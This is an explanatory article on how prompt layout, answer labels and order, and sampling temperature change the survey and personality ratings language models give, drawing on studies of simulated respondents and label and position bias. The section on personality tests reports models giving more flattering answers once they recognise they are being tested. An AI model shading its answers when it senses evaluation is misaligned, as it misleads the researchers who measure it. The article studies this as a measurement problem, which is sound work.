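# How prompt format and sampling temperature change the ratings language models give

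## How a language model answers a rating question

Language models are programs that predict text, and they power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Researchers often ask them for ratings on a fixed scale, whether to learn what values or personality a model displays, to simulate human survey respondents, or to score large numbers of essays. The rating depends on the question, the layout of the prompt (the text that goes into the model), the labels and order of the answers, and the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the answer.

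Here is the simplest kind of prompt. The statement comes from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection of questionnaire items. The word "I" and the agreement scale are additions. In IPIP's sample questionnaire, people instead rate how accurately a statement describes them.

> How far do you agree with the following statement?
>
> "I am the life of the party."
>
> 1 = strongly disagree, 2 = disagree, 3 = neither agree nor disagree, 4 = agree, 5 = strongly agree
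>
> Response:

### From the prompt to a number

A small program, the tokenizer, first cuts this text into tokens: common words, pieces of rarer words, digits, punctuation marks. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary. The model takes the sequence of numbers as input and computes one score for every token in the vocabulary, tens of thousands of them or more, as a candidate for the next position. A standard formula, the softmax, then turns the scores into probabilities. If z(i) is the score of token i, its probability is

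p(i) = exp(z(i)) / [sum of exp(z(j)) over all tokens j]

Before converting the scores to probabilities, the model divides every score by the sampling temperature. At temperature 1, this leaves the scores unchanged, and a token whose score is one point higher than another's gets about 2.7 times its probability.

Suppose the model gives the digits 1 to 5 invented probabilities of 4, 10, 16, 44 and 6 per cent. The remaining 20 per cent is spread over the rest of the vocabulary, including the word "Agree", a line break and the first word of a sentence about being an AI. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the text. If it draws "4", the researcher records a 4. For a longer answer, the model repeats the computation with "4" added to its input.

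Dividing each digit's probability by the digits' combined 80 per cent gives probabilities of 5, 12.5, 20, 55 and 7.5 per cent for the ratings 1 to 5. These make up the item's response distribution. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) obtains its five-point ratings this way, from the probabilities of the tokens "1" to "5", and uses ten random draws for models whose probabilities are unavailable. In the invented example, the mean rating is 3.475 and the most likely rating is 4. Two draws from the same model and prompt would agree only about 37 per cent of the time.

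In many vocabularies, "4" and "4" with a space in front are different tokens, so a researcher who looks up only one can miss probability the model assigns to the other. *Mind the Gap* (2025) is entirely about the choice between such tokens in multiple-choice tests.

### A document to continue, or a request to answer

What the model writes after "Response:" depends on its training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the first phase, in which developers produce a base model by training it to predict how a document continues. A base model treats the prompt above as the start of a document, which could be of several kinds. A digit comes next if the document is a completed form, the next statement if it is a blank form, and perhaps a remark about the scale if it is a textbook on survey design. When a digit follows, its probabilities reflect the many different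 people who might have filled in such a form, because the prompt doesn't identify the respondent.

To get a particular kind of respondent from a base model, a researcher therefore has to write a document in which such a person is speaking. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) uses an interview transcript. An earlier exchange establishes, for example, that the participant is a Republican, and the model continues the transcript with the participant's next answer.

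Developers make an instruction-tuned model by training a base model further on dialogues between a user and an assistant, and by adjusting it to make the assistant's replies more helpful and accurate. Before the prompt reaches such a model, software adds special tokens that mark where the user's message starts and ends and where the assistant's reply begins. *Chat templates*, a guide from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, stresses that a chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens. If the software leaves out the token that opens the reply, the model may continue the user's message instead. With the token in place, training has made a reply the most likely continuation. Our item is now a request, and the model may reply with "4" or politely explain that an AI doesn't go to parties.

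Base and instruction-tuned models both return a distribution of ratings, because the softmax gives every token a probability above zero and instruction tuning changes the scores but not the formula. However, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) argue in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* that tuning puts so much probability on one answer that repeated calls no longer behave like draws from a varied population.

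### Likert items, reversed items and scale scores

A Likert item, named after the psychologist Rensis Likert, is a statement with a symmetric range of answers from disagreement to agreement. Strictly, a Likert scale is a set of these items whose ratings the researcher adds up or averages into a composite score, although many people use the term for the five answers to a single item. The composite score treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 3 to 4 by convention, and statisticians still dispute how much harm this does.

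In the IPIP questionnaire, agreeing with "Am the life of the party" raises the extraversion score, while agreeing with "Don't talk a lot" lowers it. IPIP calls these + keyed and − keyed items. A + keyed item adds its rating r to the sum, and a − keyed item adds 6 − r. Somebody who rates the first statement 4 and the second 2 scores 4 + (6 − 2) = 8 out of a possible 10.

Questionnaires usually include reversed items to counter acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content. When a scale has as many reversed items as forward ones, a respondent's extra agreement raises one half of the sum and lowers the other half by the same amount, as *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* explains for a widely used personality questionnaire. Few questionnaires balance every scale this way. The 50-item IPIP questionnaire measures five traits with ten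 items each, and only one of its five scales is balanced. The last column below shows how much each sum, which can run from 10 to 50, would change if a respondent rated every item one point higher (and no rating was already at 5).

| Scale | + keyed items | − keyed items | Change in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Agreeableness | 6 | 4 | +2 |
| Conscientiousness | 6 | 4 | +2 |
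| Emotional stability | 2 | 8 | −6 |
| Intellect/imagination | 7 | 3 | +4 |

So a respondent who simply prefers higher numbers would appear more imaginative and much less stable. This could happen with a language model, because a digit is a token like any other and can have a high score for reasons unrelated to the statement.

A balanced scale, in which half the items are reversed, can also mislead. A respondent who answers 5 to everything gets 5 × 5 + 5 × 1 = 30 on the extraversion scale, exactly the midpoint, and looks moderately extraverted even though the content of the items made no difference. *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items* makes a related objection with the example of fatigue. If all items describe tiredness, a tired person who agrees with everything gets roughly the right score, while a rested person with the same habit gets one that is far too high. Reversing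 half the items makes the rested person's score more accurate but the tired person's less accurate. The raw ratings are therefore worth checking along with the composite score.

### What would a correct rating be?

Whether a language model's rating is correct depends on what the researcher wants the rating for. With a human respondent, it seems obvious that a correct rating is an honest and accurate one.

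Some researchers want to describe the model itself. A model doesn't go to parties, so its rating of our item cannot be accurate in the ordinary sense. The most workable standard is whether the rating predicts what the model will write in other situations. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2026) apply this standard in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, where they compare questionnaire scores for sexism, racism and morality with what models do in practical tasks. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) uses a similar standard, the probability that a model assigns to different replies in realistic scenarios.

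*R.U.Psycho?* (Schelb, Garcia and colleagues, 2025; final version published at the LREC conference in May 2026) presents a software framework for giving questionnaires to language models. In one experiment, the researchers gave the 44-item Big Five Inventory to a family of Qwen 2.5 models, released in 2024, and collected 11,000 questionnaire responses from each model. Larger models scored higher on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but this may not mean that they behave more agreeably. In another experiment, the researchers asked models whether it is morally permissible to divert a runaway trolley and, separately, whether they would divert it. The Qwen model with 7 billion parameters called the act permissible in 27.6 per cent of its responses but chose to do it in all of them. The prompts also asked the models to answer as a person with a title and a surname. Scores differed little between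 these personas in most tests, but that does not show how a model would score without a persona.

When a model stands in for people, its answers should match the distribution of answers in an actual survey, so no single rating can be correct by itself. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 59 questions about the economy from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They measured error as the share of answers that would have to change category for the simulated and human distributions to match. When the models answered as individual participants, the base models had errors between 0.25 and 0.27, and the tuned versions between 0.37 and 0.46. The base models were clearly closer to the human answers, but at best slightly better than spreading the answers evenly over the four options, which gives an error of 0.27. They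 did better on a second measure, which counts moving an answer to a nearby option as a smaller error than moving it to a distant one.

Ratings of texts or other objects can be checked against a third standard, usually the judgement of human raters. *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025), for example, compares models' ratings of metaphors with those of people who read the same metaphors. Human labels can be a poor standard, however. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) has models score the political leaning of sentences from news outlets, but the labels record the leaning of the outlet, and a left-leaning newspaper prints many neutral sentences. Agreement with these labels also varied with the rating scale. On a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1, the best and worst of 16 scales differed by 0.09 to 0.23, depending on the model and prompt style.

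Because the standards differ, the same shift can be a serious error in one use and harmless in another. In the invented distribution, 55 per cent of the answers were "agree", and a change of settings might make the model answer 4 ("agree") every time. If the researcher is simulating a population whose real answers followed the original distribution, 45 per cent of the simulated answers are now in the wrong category and nobody disagrees. If the 4 is a mark for an essay, and a panel of teachers also gave it a 4, the change is an improvement, because the earlier draws missed the teachers' mark almost half the time.

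The effect of a constant shift depends on how the ratings are used. If the average mark of every essay rises by half a point, their ranking stays the same, but more of them will reach a pass mark of 4. If the average answer of a simulated population rises by half a point, the estimate is off by that amount. A researcher's comparison of two models still holds if both shift equally, but a claim about one model may not, since a move from 2.8 to 3.3 turns mild disagreement into mild agreement.

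### The elicitation set-up

The elicitation set-up is everything the researcher chooses to get a rating: the prompt layout, the labels, the answer order, the temperature, and the method of extracting the rating from the model's output. It excludes the model and the item, because they determine what the researcher is measuring, and any persona, because it specifies whose rating the researcher wants.

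| Part of the set-up | The party item above | Schelb and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt layout | Instruction and one item | Instructions, persona and one question per prompt, with a request for structured output |
| Labels | Digits 1 to 5, each with a phrase | The questionnaire's own numbered or worded options |
| Answer order | From disagreement to agreement | The questionnaire's order; reversed in one experiment |
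| Temperature | 1 | 1, with a rule that discards very unlikely tokens |
| Reading off the rating | Probabilities of the five digits | Up to 64 tokens of free text, which a program matches to the closest option |

Schelb and colleagues keep the models, prompt template, personas and questionnaire in a single configuration file so that others can repeat the experiment. Researchers can also vary parts of the set-up deliberately. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026), each simulated survey respondent gets one of three versions of the instructions and answers 100 questions in random order, and the prompt can include up to three of that respondent's earlier answers.

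Researchers who work with people have less reason to worry about such choices. According to IPIP, item order and the number of answer options generally matter little, and users may pick almost any format they like. That advice is based on human respondents, whereas a language model computes the score of every possible answer from a sequence of tokens, which changes with the format.

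## Single questions and partly completed questionnaires

Most questionnaires have many items, so a researcher must decide how much to put in each prompt. One option is to put each item in a separate prompt, like the one for "I am the life of the party". Schelb and colleagues do this and describe it as the usual practice. The other layouts put several items, and often their answers, in the same prompt.

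### The layouts

A researcher can present all the items at once and ask for all the ratings in one reply:

> Rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Reply with three numbers, in order.
>
> 1. I feel comfortable around people.
> 2. I don't talk a lot.
> 3. I am the life of the party.

A partly completed questionnaire looks like a form that somebody has stopped filling in:

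> Rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).
>
> 1. I feel comfortable around people. Answer: 4
> 2. I don't talk a lot. Answer: 2
> 3. I am the life of the party. Answer:

The 4 and the 2 may be the model's own answers, which the software recorded and pasted into the next prompt. This is called "response memory" in the 2022 experiment on GPT-3's values. The researcher may also have made the answers up or copied them from a real person's questionnaire. If the text is the same, the model's response distribution for the third item is the same too, because the text is the model's only input. But the source affects which combinations of answers appear in the prompt. A model usually gives answers to which it assigns a high probability, while a real person may give a combination that the model would almost never produce.

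An interview transcript presents the same information in the form of a plain-text dialogue. "Interviewer:" introduces each question, "Me:" introduces each answer, and the prompt ends after the last "Me:". With chat turns, the software sends each question as a separate user message and keeps the earlier replies in the conversation. Special tokens mark those replies as the assistant's, so an instruction-tuned model does receive a sign that they are supposed to be its own.

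In *QSTN*, Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) present software that can switch between three of these layouts, which they call single-item, battery (all items at once) and sequential (chat turns).

### What each layout measures

A single-item prompt gives the probability

P(answer k | item k)

where the vertical bar means "given". In a partly completed questionnaire, an interview transcript or a series of chat turns, the probability is

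P(answer k | item 1, answer 1, ..., item k−1, answer k−1, item k)

When the prompt contains all the items, the later items come before the model's first answer, so even the rating of item 1 can depend on item 20.

These probabilities can differ without either being wrong. Suppose half of a population is outgoing and half is reserved. Outgoing people agree with any statement about being sociable 80 per cent of the time, and reserved people 20 per cent of the time. If we know nothing about a respondent, the probability that they agree with such a statement is 0.5. If they have already agreed with one, the probability that they are outgoing is 0.8, so the probability that they agree with the next is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they disagreed with the first, the probability that they agree with the next is 0.32.

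The average of 0.68 and 0.32 is again 0.5, so in this population both layouts give the same mean rating but very different respondents. If the answers to ten statements come from ten single-item prompts, they are as unrelated as answers from ten different people, and the number of agreements has a standard deviation of 1.6, compared with 3.3 for real members of this population. A researcher who built simulated people this way would get the right average but far too few people with extreme scores. *SCBO* (2026) similarly says that answers to questions about the same attitude should be strongly correlated in simulated surveys, and it puts related questions into the same prompt so that later answers can depend on earlier ones.

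A language model's averages don't have to match, because nothing in the computation forces the results from two different prompts to agree. People aren't perfectly consistent either. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) cites a poll about Bill Clinton and Al Gore in which agreement moved by up to eight percentage points depending on which politician came first. The share of respondents who gave different answers for the two men hardly changed (22.1 against 22.5 per cent). A difference between layouts is therefore not necessarily an error when a model simulates people, because people's answers may also depend on the earlier questions.

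*CAPE* (2025) argues for keeping earlier questions and answers in the prompt because tutoring systems and social chatbots hold long conversations, in which context shapes the replies. This is a fair objection to single-item prompts, although a series of 50 personality items is not much like a tutoring session. Schelb and colleagues say that comparing the two approaches fairly would need further research.

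### How earlier answers can change the next one

A model can infer from earlier answers what kind of respondent is filling in the form. This is the mechanism in the calculation above, and we'd expect it from a model trained to continue documents. One answer can affect another even when the questions have no logical connection, such as questions about a person's age and their opinion of a political party.

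A second possibility is that the model keeps its answers consistent. Someone who has just agreed that they love crowds will rarely write in the next line that they avoid people. However, according to *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), which examines the validity of psychological tests for language models, answers become less stable as a session gets longer, and by the end a model may contradict its earlier answers to identical content.

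The model may also just repeat labels from the prompt. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) found that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, tended to give answers that were frequent in the prompt or appeared near its end when it was given classification tasks with a few solved examples. In one case, three-quarters of the examples were labelled Positive but the last was labelled Negative, and GPT-3 labelled nearly 90 per cent of new cases Negative. In a questionnaire, a run of 4s could make another 4 more likely, whatever the next statement is.

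Presenting several items together can reveal that they belong to a personality test. A single remark about parties could appear in many contexts, but five such statements in a row are easy to recognize as test items. The model might then give the answers that make a good impression.

An experimenter can tell these mechanisms apart by changing the earlier answers. The table shows the expected rating for "I don't talk a lot" if each mechanism acted alone, assuming that being talkative makes a good impression.

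| Mechanism | Earlier items on enjoying company all rated 5 | The same items all rated 1 | Earlier answers give only age and occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring the kind of respondent | Low | High | Depends on the age and occupation |
| Keeping answers consistent | Low | High | No effect |
| Repeating labels | 5 | 1 | No effect |
| Recognising a personality test | Low | Low | No effect |

Several mechanisms probably act together, and their mix may differ between models. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) reports that the influence of a model's earlier answers on later ones varies between models, between releases of a model with different post-training (the training applied to the base model), and between system prompts (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation). The researchers could weaken this influence by disabling part of a model's internal computation, but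 in some models this also changed the answers to questions asked alone, so the method does not remove only the influence of earlier answers.

### Real people's answers in the prompt

In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) used interview transcripts to simulate American voters with GPT-3. They took twelve questions from the 2016 American National Election Studies, a large survey of voters, about topics such as gender, race, churchgoing, party and vote. For each of 4,270 respondents, they wrote twelve transcripts, each ending with a different unanswered question after the person's real answers to the other eleven. This gave more than 50,000 prompts. GPT-3 generated five tokens for each prompt at a temperature of 0.7, and a program accepted the result only if it matched one of the permitted answers.

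The researchers used Cramér's V to test whether GPT-3's answers were related to one another in the same way as people's. V is 0 when two answers are unrelated and 1 when one determines the other. For example, V between ideology and party was 0.37 in the human data and 0.32 when GPT-3 supplied the party. Across all pairs of questions, GPT-3's values averaged only 0.026 lower than the human ones.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. With up to 73 different ages and 1,782 respondents, V would be about 0.20 by chance alone, and in the human data it is between 0.18 and 0.25 for every pair that includes age. GPT-3 could therefore match these values without reproducing any real relationship between age and the other answers. The results also don't clearly show that GPT-3 inferred, say, a person's politics from their gender, because the prompt usually also contained the person's party and vote.

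GPT-3's estimates of how many people gave each answer were often very inaccurate. Among respondents with complete data, 7.8 per cent of the human voters had chosen somebody other than Trump or Clinton, against 52.3 per cent of GPT-3's simulated voters. GPT-3's sample was also 97 per cent white with an average age of 35, when the real figures were 80 per cent and 50. So a layout can preserve much of the relationship between answers and still badly misestimate how many people hold an opinion.

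In another part of the study, GPT-3 completed the sentence "In 2016, I voted for" after a short first-person description of the respondent. Its average probability of a Trump vote was 0.432, close to the 0.477 in the survey. The same model therefore appears to forecast the election well in one layout and poorly in the other, though layout may not explain the whole difference, because the sentence-completion version counted only votes for the two main candidates and used somewhat different background facts.

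The appendix repeats the transcript experiment at two other temperatures.

| Temperature | Mean difference in V (GPT-3 minus human) | Standard deviation of the difference | Respondents with complete data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | +0.059 | 0.141 | 2,518 |
| 0.7 | −0.026 | 0.068 | 1,782 |
| 1.0 | −0.031 | 0.070 | 1,022 |

At a temperature of 0.001, GPT-3 almost always gives its most likely answer, so when a group of voters leans slightly toward one answer, GPT-3 gives that answer for almost all of them. This exaggerates the relationships between answers. GPT-3 also described every respondent as white at this setting, so the researchers had to leave race out of that comparison. Results changed little between 0.7 and 1.0. The three rows do not cover the same people, because higher temperatures produced more unusable answers. The researchers also ran each setting only once.

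A more modest use of real answers is to fill in questions that a person skipped or never received. In *LLMs as survey respondents*, Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026) tested this with Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT 5.6 Luna and Mistral 4 Small. They used 22 questions about automated cars, answered by 500 people, and 21 about light electric vehicles, answered by 426. They listed 20, 50 or 80 per cent of one person's answers in the prompt and asked the model for the rest.

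For comparison, they built a much simpler predictor. It turns each question and possible answer into a sentence and represents the sentence as an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then picks the answer whose sentence is closest to something the person has already said. It does not model what kind of person is answering. If language models did no better, there would be little reason to think they do more than match similar questions.

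On automated cars, all three models agreed with the human answers better than the simple predictor did, however many answers were known. On light electric vehicles, Gemini had a clear advantage over the predictor when 50 or 80 per cent of the answers were known, GPT had one only at 50 per cent, and Mistral never did. With 20 per cent, or about four known answers, no model beat the predictor. One possible reason for the difference between the surveys is that the data on automated cars are public and may have been in the models' training data, while the data on light electric vehicles are not public. The training data may also have included many similar studies of automated cars.

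The instructions described the model as "a consistent survey respondent". Rewording this description made little difference. In a check with 100 respondents, Gemini's agreement with the human answers stayed between 0.61 and 0.62 on weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When the researchers told the models to contradict the earlier answers, agreement fell to −0.45 for Gemini and below −0.3 for the other two. Repeating labels cannot by itself explain this reversal, because the labels in the prompt stayed the same. But every version of the main instruction asked for consistency, so we don't know how strongly the earlier answers would influence the models without that request. Each model also rated certain items too high or too low, however much of the person's questionnaire it had.

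### The model's own answers in the prompt

Kreutner and colleagues compared layouts without giving the models any human ratings. They had ten instruction-tuned models play 7,530 participants in the same American election survey, using descriptions of each person's background and politics. The models rated each participant's feelings towards 16 social groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), with each item alone, all items at once, or one item per chat turn.

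The layout barely affected how accurately the models predicted individuals' ratings. Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model, missed a person's rating by 17.9 points on average with single items, 17.7 with all items at once and 18.2 with chat turns. The layout had more effect on how well the simulated ratings reproduced the spread of human ratings within groups defined by race, gender and ideology. The researchers measured this by the average distance the simulated ratings would have to move to match the human distribution.

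| Model | Single items | All items at once | Chat turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.7 | 13.6 | 14.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 16.4 | 13.4 | 14.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 16.4 | 17.6 | 16.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.5 | 18.2 | 18.7 |

Most models did better when other items were in the prompt, but Gemma 3 4B did not, so a result for one model does not show which format is better for another. Llama 3.3 70B improved most on feelings towards gay and lesbian people. With the other questions and answers in the prompt, its ratings moved towards the middle of the scale, where more of the human ratings were. The other ratings may have shown the model how a typical respondent uses such a scale, though the experiment does not test this.

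Computing time may decide which layout to use in large studies. For Llama 3.3 70B, the full run took about one and a half hours with all items at once, three and a half with single items, and nine and a half with chat turns, because each new turn includes the whole earlier conversation. Kreutner and colleagues recommend presenting all items at once by default when the description of each person is long, provided researchers first check the other layouts on their own model and task.

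### When the items reveal a personality test

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, varied how many items of a personality test shared a prompt. Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. The test had 100 IPIP items on the Big Five, a standard set of five personality traits. The model received between 1 and 20 items at a time and had to reply with that many numbers, and each batch started a new session. These are GPT-4's mean scores on the five-point scale, over 30 runs:

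| Trait | 1 item per prompt | 20 items per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

All five moved in the socially desirable direction, by an average of 1.2 standard deviations of human scores. This is a very large change for a choice that many researchers would make for convenience. The other models moved the same way. Going from 1 to 10 items per prompt changed scores by an average of 1.06 human standard deviations for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.18 for Llama 2. Salecha and colleagues conclude that larger and newer models shift more, although Claude 3 Haiku (0.29) moved less than the older GPT-3.5 (0.48).

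The researchers attribute the change to recognition of the test. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90 per cent of the time, while GPT-3.5 did so 45 per cent of the time. More convincingly, when the researchers told GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five test and gave it only one item, with no earlier answers to copy or stay consistent with, its scores shifted about as much as with five items per prompt. So telling the model about the test is enough to produce a shift of this size, though consistency between answers could still add to it in longer batches.

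The shift was about the same size at temperatures from 0 to 1.2, with paraphrased items, and with items in random order. Reversing the items did change it. GPT-4's average shift was 0.76 points when every item described the positive end of its trait and 0.37 when every item described the opposite end. An increasing tendency to agree would raise most of the desirable scores in the first version and lower them in the second. If this tendency simply adds to the effect of desirability, the average of the two figures, about 0.57 points, is the part due to desirability. This is a rough estimate, because the negations in the reversed items may have had effects of their own.

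With one item per prompt, four of GPT-4's five scores were within about a third of a point of the midpoint, and extraversion was exactly 3.00. Part of the change may also have come from GPT-4 often answering "neither" to isolated statements about a personality it doesn't have, then choosing one side of the scale once the prompt looked like a proper questionnaire. Mean scores alone cannot show how often this happened.

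*Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026) extended the comparison to questionnaires on anxiety, depression, drinking and lifestyle. O'Malley asked four models from 2024 to answer as a random member of the public, giving them either one item or the whole questionnaire per prompt. Scores were significantly healthier with the whole questionnaire in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and questionnaire. GPT-4o mini's depression score fell from 17.5 to 5.6 out of 27. On the drinking questionnaire, however, GPT-4o's score hardly changed, and GPT-4o mini's rose from 2.5 to 5.2, indicating more drinking.

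O'Malley does not treat it as proven that the models recognise the test. A longer prompt might also lead to more clinical language, or its mixture of positive and negative items might pull answers towards the middle. His data fit another explanation, that a complete form helps a model simulate a more ordinary member of the public, who is neither severely depressed nor a complete abstainer. In 15 of the 16 combinations, the complete form gave a score nearer to the published average for people, though only barely for GPT-4o mini's drinking. This remains a conjecture, because the published averages come from particular populations and O'Malley uses them only for orientation. Even so, when a model is supposed to simulate people, a more desirable answer is not necessarily a less accurate one.

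In any layout, researchers can also make it harder for a model to give a flattering answer. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) replaces Likert items with forced choices between statements that are about equally desirable, such as one about being organised and one about being kind. Across nine instruction-tuned models, this reduced socially desirable answering while the scores still reflected the personality assigned in the prompt. The balance between reducing socially desirable answers and preserving the assigned personality varied by model.

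## Answer labels, answer order and the wording of the scale

Even a prompt with a single item usually lists the possible answers, each with a label such as a letter or a digit. A model may favour an answer because of its label, which is called label bias, or because of its place in the list, which is called position bias.

### Telling the two biases apart

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question in which the first answer is always labelled A and the second B. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. The order-adjusted response is the average over both orders, (0.7 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.55. The model therefore leans slightly towards "yes", but a researcher who used only one order would have reported a clear majority for "yes" or for "no", depending on the order.

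The first answer gets 0.7 in one order and 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 in the other, or 0.65 on average, when an unbiased model would give it 0.5. The bias could be toward the letter A or toward the top of the list, because A is always at the top. To separate the two, the researcher also has to print lists that start with B. The probabilities for those lists (the third and fourth rows) are invented too.

| List as printed | Probability of "yes" | Probability of the answer labelled A | Probability of the first answer |
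|---|---|---|---|
| A. yes, B. no | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| A. no, B. yes | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B. yes, A. no | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B. no, A. yes | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

Without bias, the last two averages would both be 0.5, so this model has a label bias of 0.10 and a position bias of 0.05.

The order-adjusted response doesn't distinguish a model that always picks A from one that gives "yes" and "no" equal probability in every order, since both get 0.5. Averaging can also weaken a real preference. Suppose a model would answer "yes" with a probability of 0.8 if the labels had no effect, but the letter A raises an answer's score by four points. The softmax turns those four points into a factor of about 55, which changes the odds of "yes" from 4:1 to 218:1 when "yes" is labelled A, and to 1:14 when it is labelled B. The two probabilities are 0.995 and 0.068,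 and their average is 0.53. The adjusted response still favors "yes", but much less strongly than the original 0.8.

### Reversing a rating scale

Researchers can freely shuffle answers that have no natural order, such as a list of religions. The five answers on a rating scale can be arranged in 120 ways, but only two run in order, from disagreement to agreement or the reverse. With an arrangement such as "agree, strongly disagree, neither, strongly agree, disagree", a change in the ratings might come from the unusual layout rather than from a preference for certain positions. Researchers therefore usually only reverse the scale. This leaves the middle answer where it was, so averaging the ratings from the two directions cannot remove a preference for the middle position.

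There are two ways to reverse a numbered scale:

| Place in the list | Original | Reversed, same numbers | Reversed, new numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 = strongly disagree | 5 = strongly agree | 1 = strongly agree |
| Last | 5 = strongly agree | 1 = strongly disagree | 5 = strongly disagree |

If a researcher reverses the order of the answers but each phrase keeps its number, only the positions change. A model biased toward the digit 4 will choose "agree" too often in both versions. If the phrases get new numbers, 4 means "agree" in one version and "disagree" in the other. The bias then changes the model's answers between versions, but the researcher cannot tell it from a position bias. *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023) uses new numbers, so 1 on its seven-point scale means strong disagreement in one version and strong agreement in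 the other.

### Forty-three models answer census questions

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner measured these biases in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023, published at NeurIPS 2024), using 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. They tested 43 base and instruction-tuned models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Each prompt contained one question with lettered answers, and the researchers calculated the response distribution from the probabilities each model assigned to the letters. They compared these distributions with the answers of about 3.2 million people.

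They measured how evenly a model spreads its answers with normalised entropy:

H = −[sum of p(i) × log p(i) over all answers i] / log k

Here p(i) is the probability of answer i and k is the number of answers. H is 1 if all answers are equally likely and 0 if one answer is certain. A split of 90 to 10 gives 0.47.

In the census data, the entropy of people's answers varies greatly between questions. People divide almost evenly between male and female, but most answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past 12 months. When the researchers listed the answers in the census order, the entropy of a base model's answers was similar for both questions and depended mainly on the model's size. The researchers therefore suspected that the models were reacting more to the format than to the questions.

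To test this, they put the answers in every possible order while the letters stayed in alphabetical order. They defined A-bias as

A-bias = P(A) − 1/k

where P(A) is the average probability of choosing whichever answer has the letter A. In the yes-or-no example, with A always first, this is 0.65 − 0.5 = 0.15. All the models had substantial A-bias, and those with a few billion parameters or fewer often put nearly all their probability on a single letter. Instruction-tuned models had about as much as base models. Just by reversing the two answers to the question about sex, a researcher could make GPT-2 appear to represent a population with far too many women instead of far too many men.

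This measure combines label and position bias because A always came first. In a further experiment on several families of models, the researchers randomised letters and positions separately, as in the four-row example. Most questions showed both biases. Label bias was more common and remained widespread in large models, while position bias declined more with model size.

The researchers suspected that models tend to choose the label A because many English sentences begin with the word "A". When they replaced the label B with I, which starts even more sentences, small models chose I more often. They also tried letters that are about equally common in English, such as R, S and N. This made label bias somewhat less common but position bias much stronger, so neutral labels alone don't remove the effect of the format.

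### What remains after averaging over the orders

Averaged over the different answer orders, the base models' normalised entropy was close to 1 for every question, meaning that they gave all the answers about the same probability, whether the question was about sex, health insurance or childbirth. Averaging can cause some of this uniformity, as the example with the four-point bonus shows, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the larger base models often gave nearly uniform answers even before averaging.

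The adjusted answers of instruction-tuned models varied more from question to question, but they weren't consistently closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest, but even its answers were nearer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions. Among models above 70 billion parameters, though, instruction tuning appeared to bring the answers closer to the census.

The prompt asks about "this person" without describing anybody, so an even split may be a sensible answer to a question about sex, but not to one about whether the person has recently given birth. The researchers repeated the experiment with eight other prompt styles. One told the model to answer as if it lived in an American household, while others named the survey, addressed the model as "you", or used a chat or interview format. The researchers report that their results held across all of these styles,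 although cost limited this check to models with publicly available weights.

### Why a model can seem to agree with a group

Researchers often compare a model's answers with those of different groups to find out whose opinions it reflects. If the model's answers are nearly uniform, it will look closest to whichever group is most evenly divided. Suppose a model gives "yes" and "no" equal probability, one group splits 60 to 40, and another splits 90 to 10. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured the difference in the census experiment with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

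KL = sum of p(i) × log[p(i) / q(i)] over all answers i

where p(i) is the model's probability of answer i and q(i) is the group's. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.02 for the first group and 0.51 for the second. It makes no difference whether the majority in either group says yes or no. The model appears much better aligned with the first group without having any opinion at all.

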